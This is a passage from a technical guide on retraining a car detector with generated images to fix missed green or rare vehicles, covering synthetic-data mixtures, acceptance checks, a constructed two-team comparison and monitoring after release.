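| Average of all 13 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 66.9 |

Zhu and colleagues recommend one rendered image for every two real ones, because YOLO11m achieved the best score of all with that mixture. But it improved only five of the 13 detectors and made seven worse. The evidence against the larger amount of rendered images is stronger, since 12 of the 13 detectors did worse with it than with real images alone.

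Several features of the experiment make small differences unreliable. The researchers report one score for each combination, and they used a different computer, and in some cases different batch sizes, to train the detectors that used no rendered images. The test images came from the same drives as the real training images, which favours detectors trained on real images. Since the paper reports scores by class for only one mixture, it doesn't show whether the rendered images helped with rare vehicles in particular.

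Other tasks have different best mixtures. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment on construction sites in which accuracy peaked when 80% of the images were synthetic. *M4World* (2026) adapts a driving-scene generator to each rare object with half rare and half ordinary clips, because the ordinary clips keep the generator from drifting away from normal traffic.

To choose how many new images to add, the engineer can train with new images making up different shares of the set, such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and plot the miss rate for the rare cars and for all others. The engineer can stop adding images when the miss rate stops falling for the rare cars or starts rising for the others. In experiments by Fremont and colleagues, the benefit of images with overlapping cars levelled off at about 20%, but correcting for a single colour may take much less.

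### Acceptance checks

As with the main outcome of a paired test, the engineer should decide what counts as success before seeing any results.

Some car models and at least one image generator should stay out of training. If the detector finds green cars in images from the generator it trained on but misses them in images from another, it has probably learned to recognise the first generator's style. If it finds only the car models it trained on, the repair was too narrow.

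Real images are essential, and they should show many different vehicles. Lee and colleagues left emergency vehicles out of their experiments because the validation data contained only one, shown in many nearly identical frames. A perfect score on one vehicle is almost no evidence of how a detector will perform on others. If a detector finds all of 60 different cars, its true miss rate is probably below 5%, provided the cars are typical of those it will encounter.

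The engineer needs to do several training runs each with the old data, the new data and the control data, which adds more ordinary cars. The engineer should look at the worst run as well as the average, since only one detector will go into the product.

Comparing the old and new detectors on the same images, subgroup by subgroup, can show whether the repair made detection worse in other subgroups. The UrbanCars results are a reason to include subgroups that combine attributes, such as common colours in unusual places. False boxes need a separate check because a detector can find more green cars by accepting more doubtful boxes.

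Finally, the engineer should search for failures again using new scenes. The search will almost certainly find some, as it did after every round of retraining by Dreossi and colleagues, so finding a failure isn't a reason to reject the detector. It is more useful to compare how often the old and new detectors fail on the same randomly chosen scenes, and to check whether any new failure is serious.

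In a constructed example, two teams each add 421 generated green cars to their training data and train five detectors. They require a miss rate of at most 10% on 300 real green cars, with no detector above 12%, and a drop of at most 0.5 points on 5,000 other real cars.

| Check | Before | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on new green cars from the training generator | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| Misses on withheld car models from another generator | 21% | 8% | 17% |
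| Misses on real green cars, average of five runs | 20% | 8% | 18% |
| Range over the five runs | 18–22% | 7–10% | 11–25% |
| Real green cars, control with extra ordinary cars | – | 19% | 19% |
| Misses on other real cars | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| False boxes per 100 images | 3.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Failures in new random scenes | 6% | 4% | 7% |

Team A passes. Its detectors improved on real cars in every run, the control shows that extra data alone would have done little, and detection of other cars barely got worse. Team B fails, although it has the best score in the top row, because its detectors learned to find green cars from one generator but not real green cars. Many of their false boxes are on hedges, which suggests that the detectors learned from the new images to treat green areas as cars.

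### Monitoring after release

A detector that passes its tests can still get worse in use as new car models appear, popular paint colours change or the product moves to another country. Misses are hard to monitor because a missed car leaves no box in the log. One sign of a miss is a gap in a track, for example when the detector finds a car in ten frames, loses it for three and finds it again. Another is a disagreement with a second sensor, or with a larger detector that is too slow to run in the vehicle but can process stored images later.

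People should also regularly label a random sample of recorded images without seeing the detector's boxes, because these signals can miss some failures. If the detector never finds three-wheeled vans, for example, it won't create a track that could have a gap in it, and a larger detector trained on the same data may miss them too.

A random sample will contain few rare cars. If a new model makes up one car in 200, the engineer will find about 50 of them by labelling 10,000 cars. The engineer can find more by searching recordings from places and times where such cars are likely, such as a taxi rank or a delivery depot, as long as the search doesn't rely on the detector's own output. The engineer should keep the miss rates from these extra images separate from the overall rate, because the extra images don't represent normal traffic. If a subgroup's miss rate exceeds the acceptance limit, the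 engineer should recheck visibility and labels before collecting more training images.
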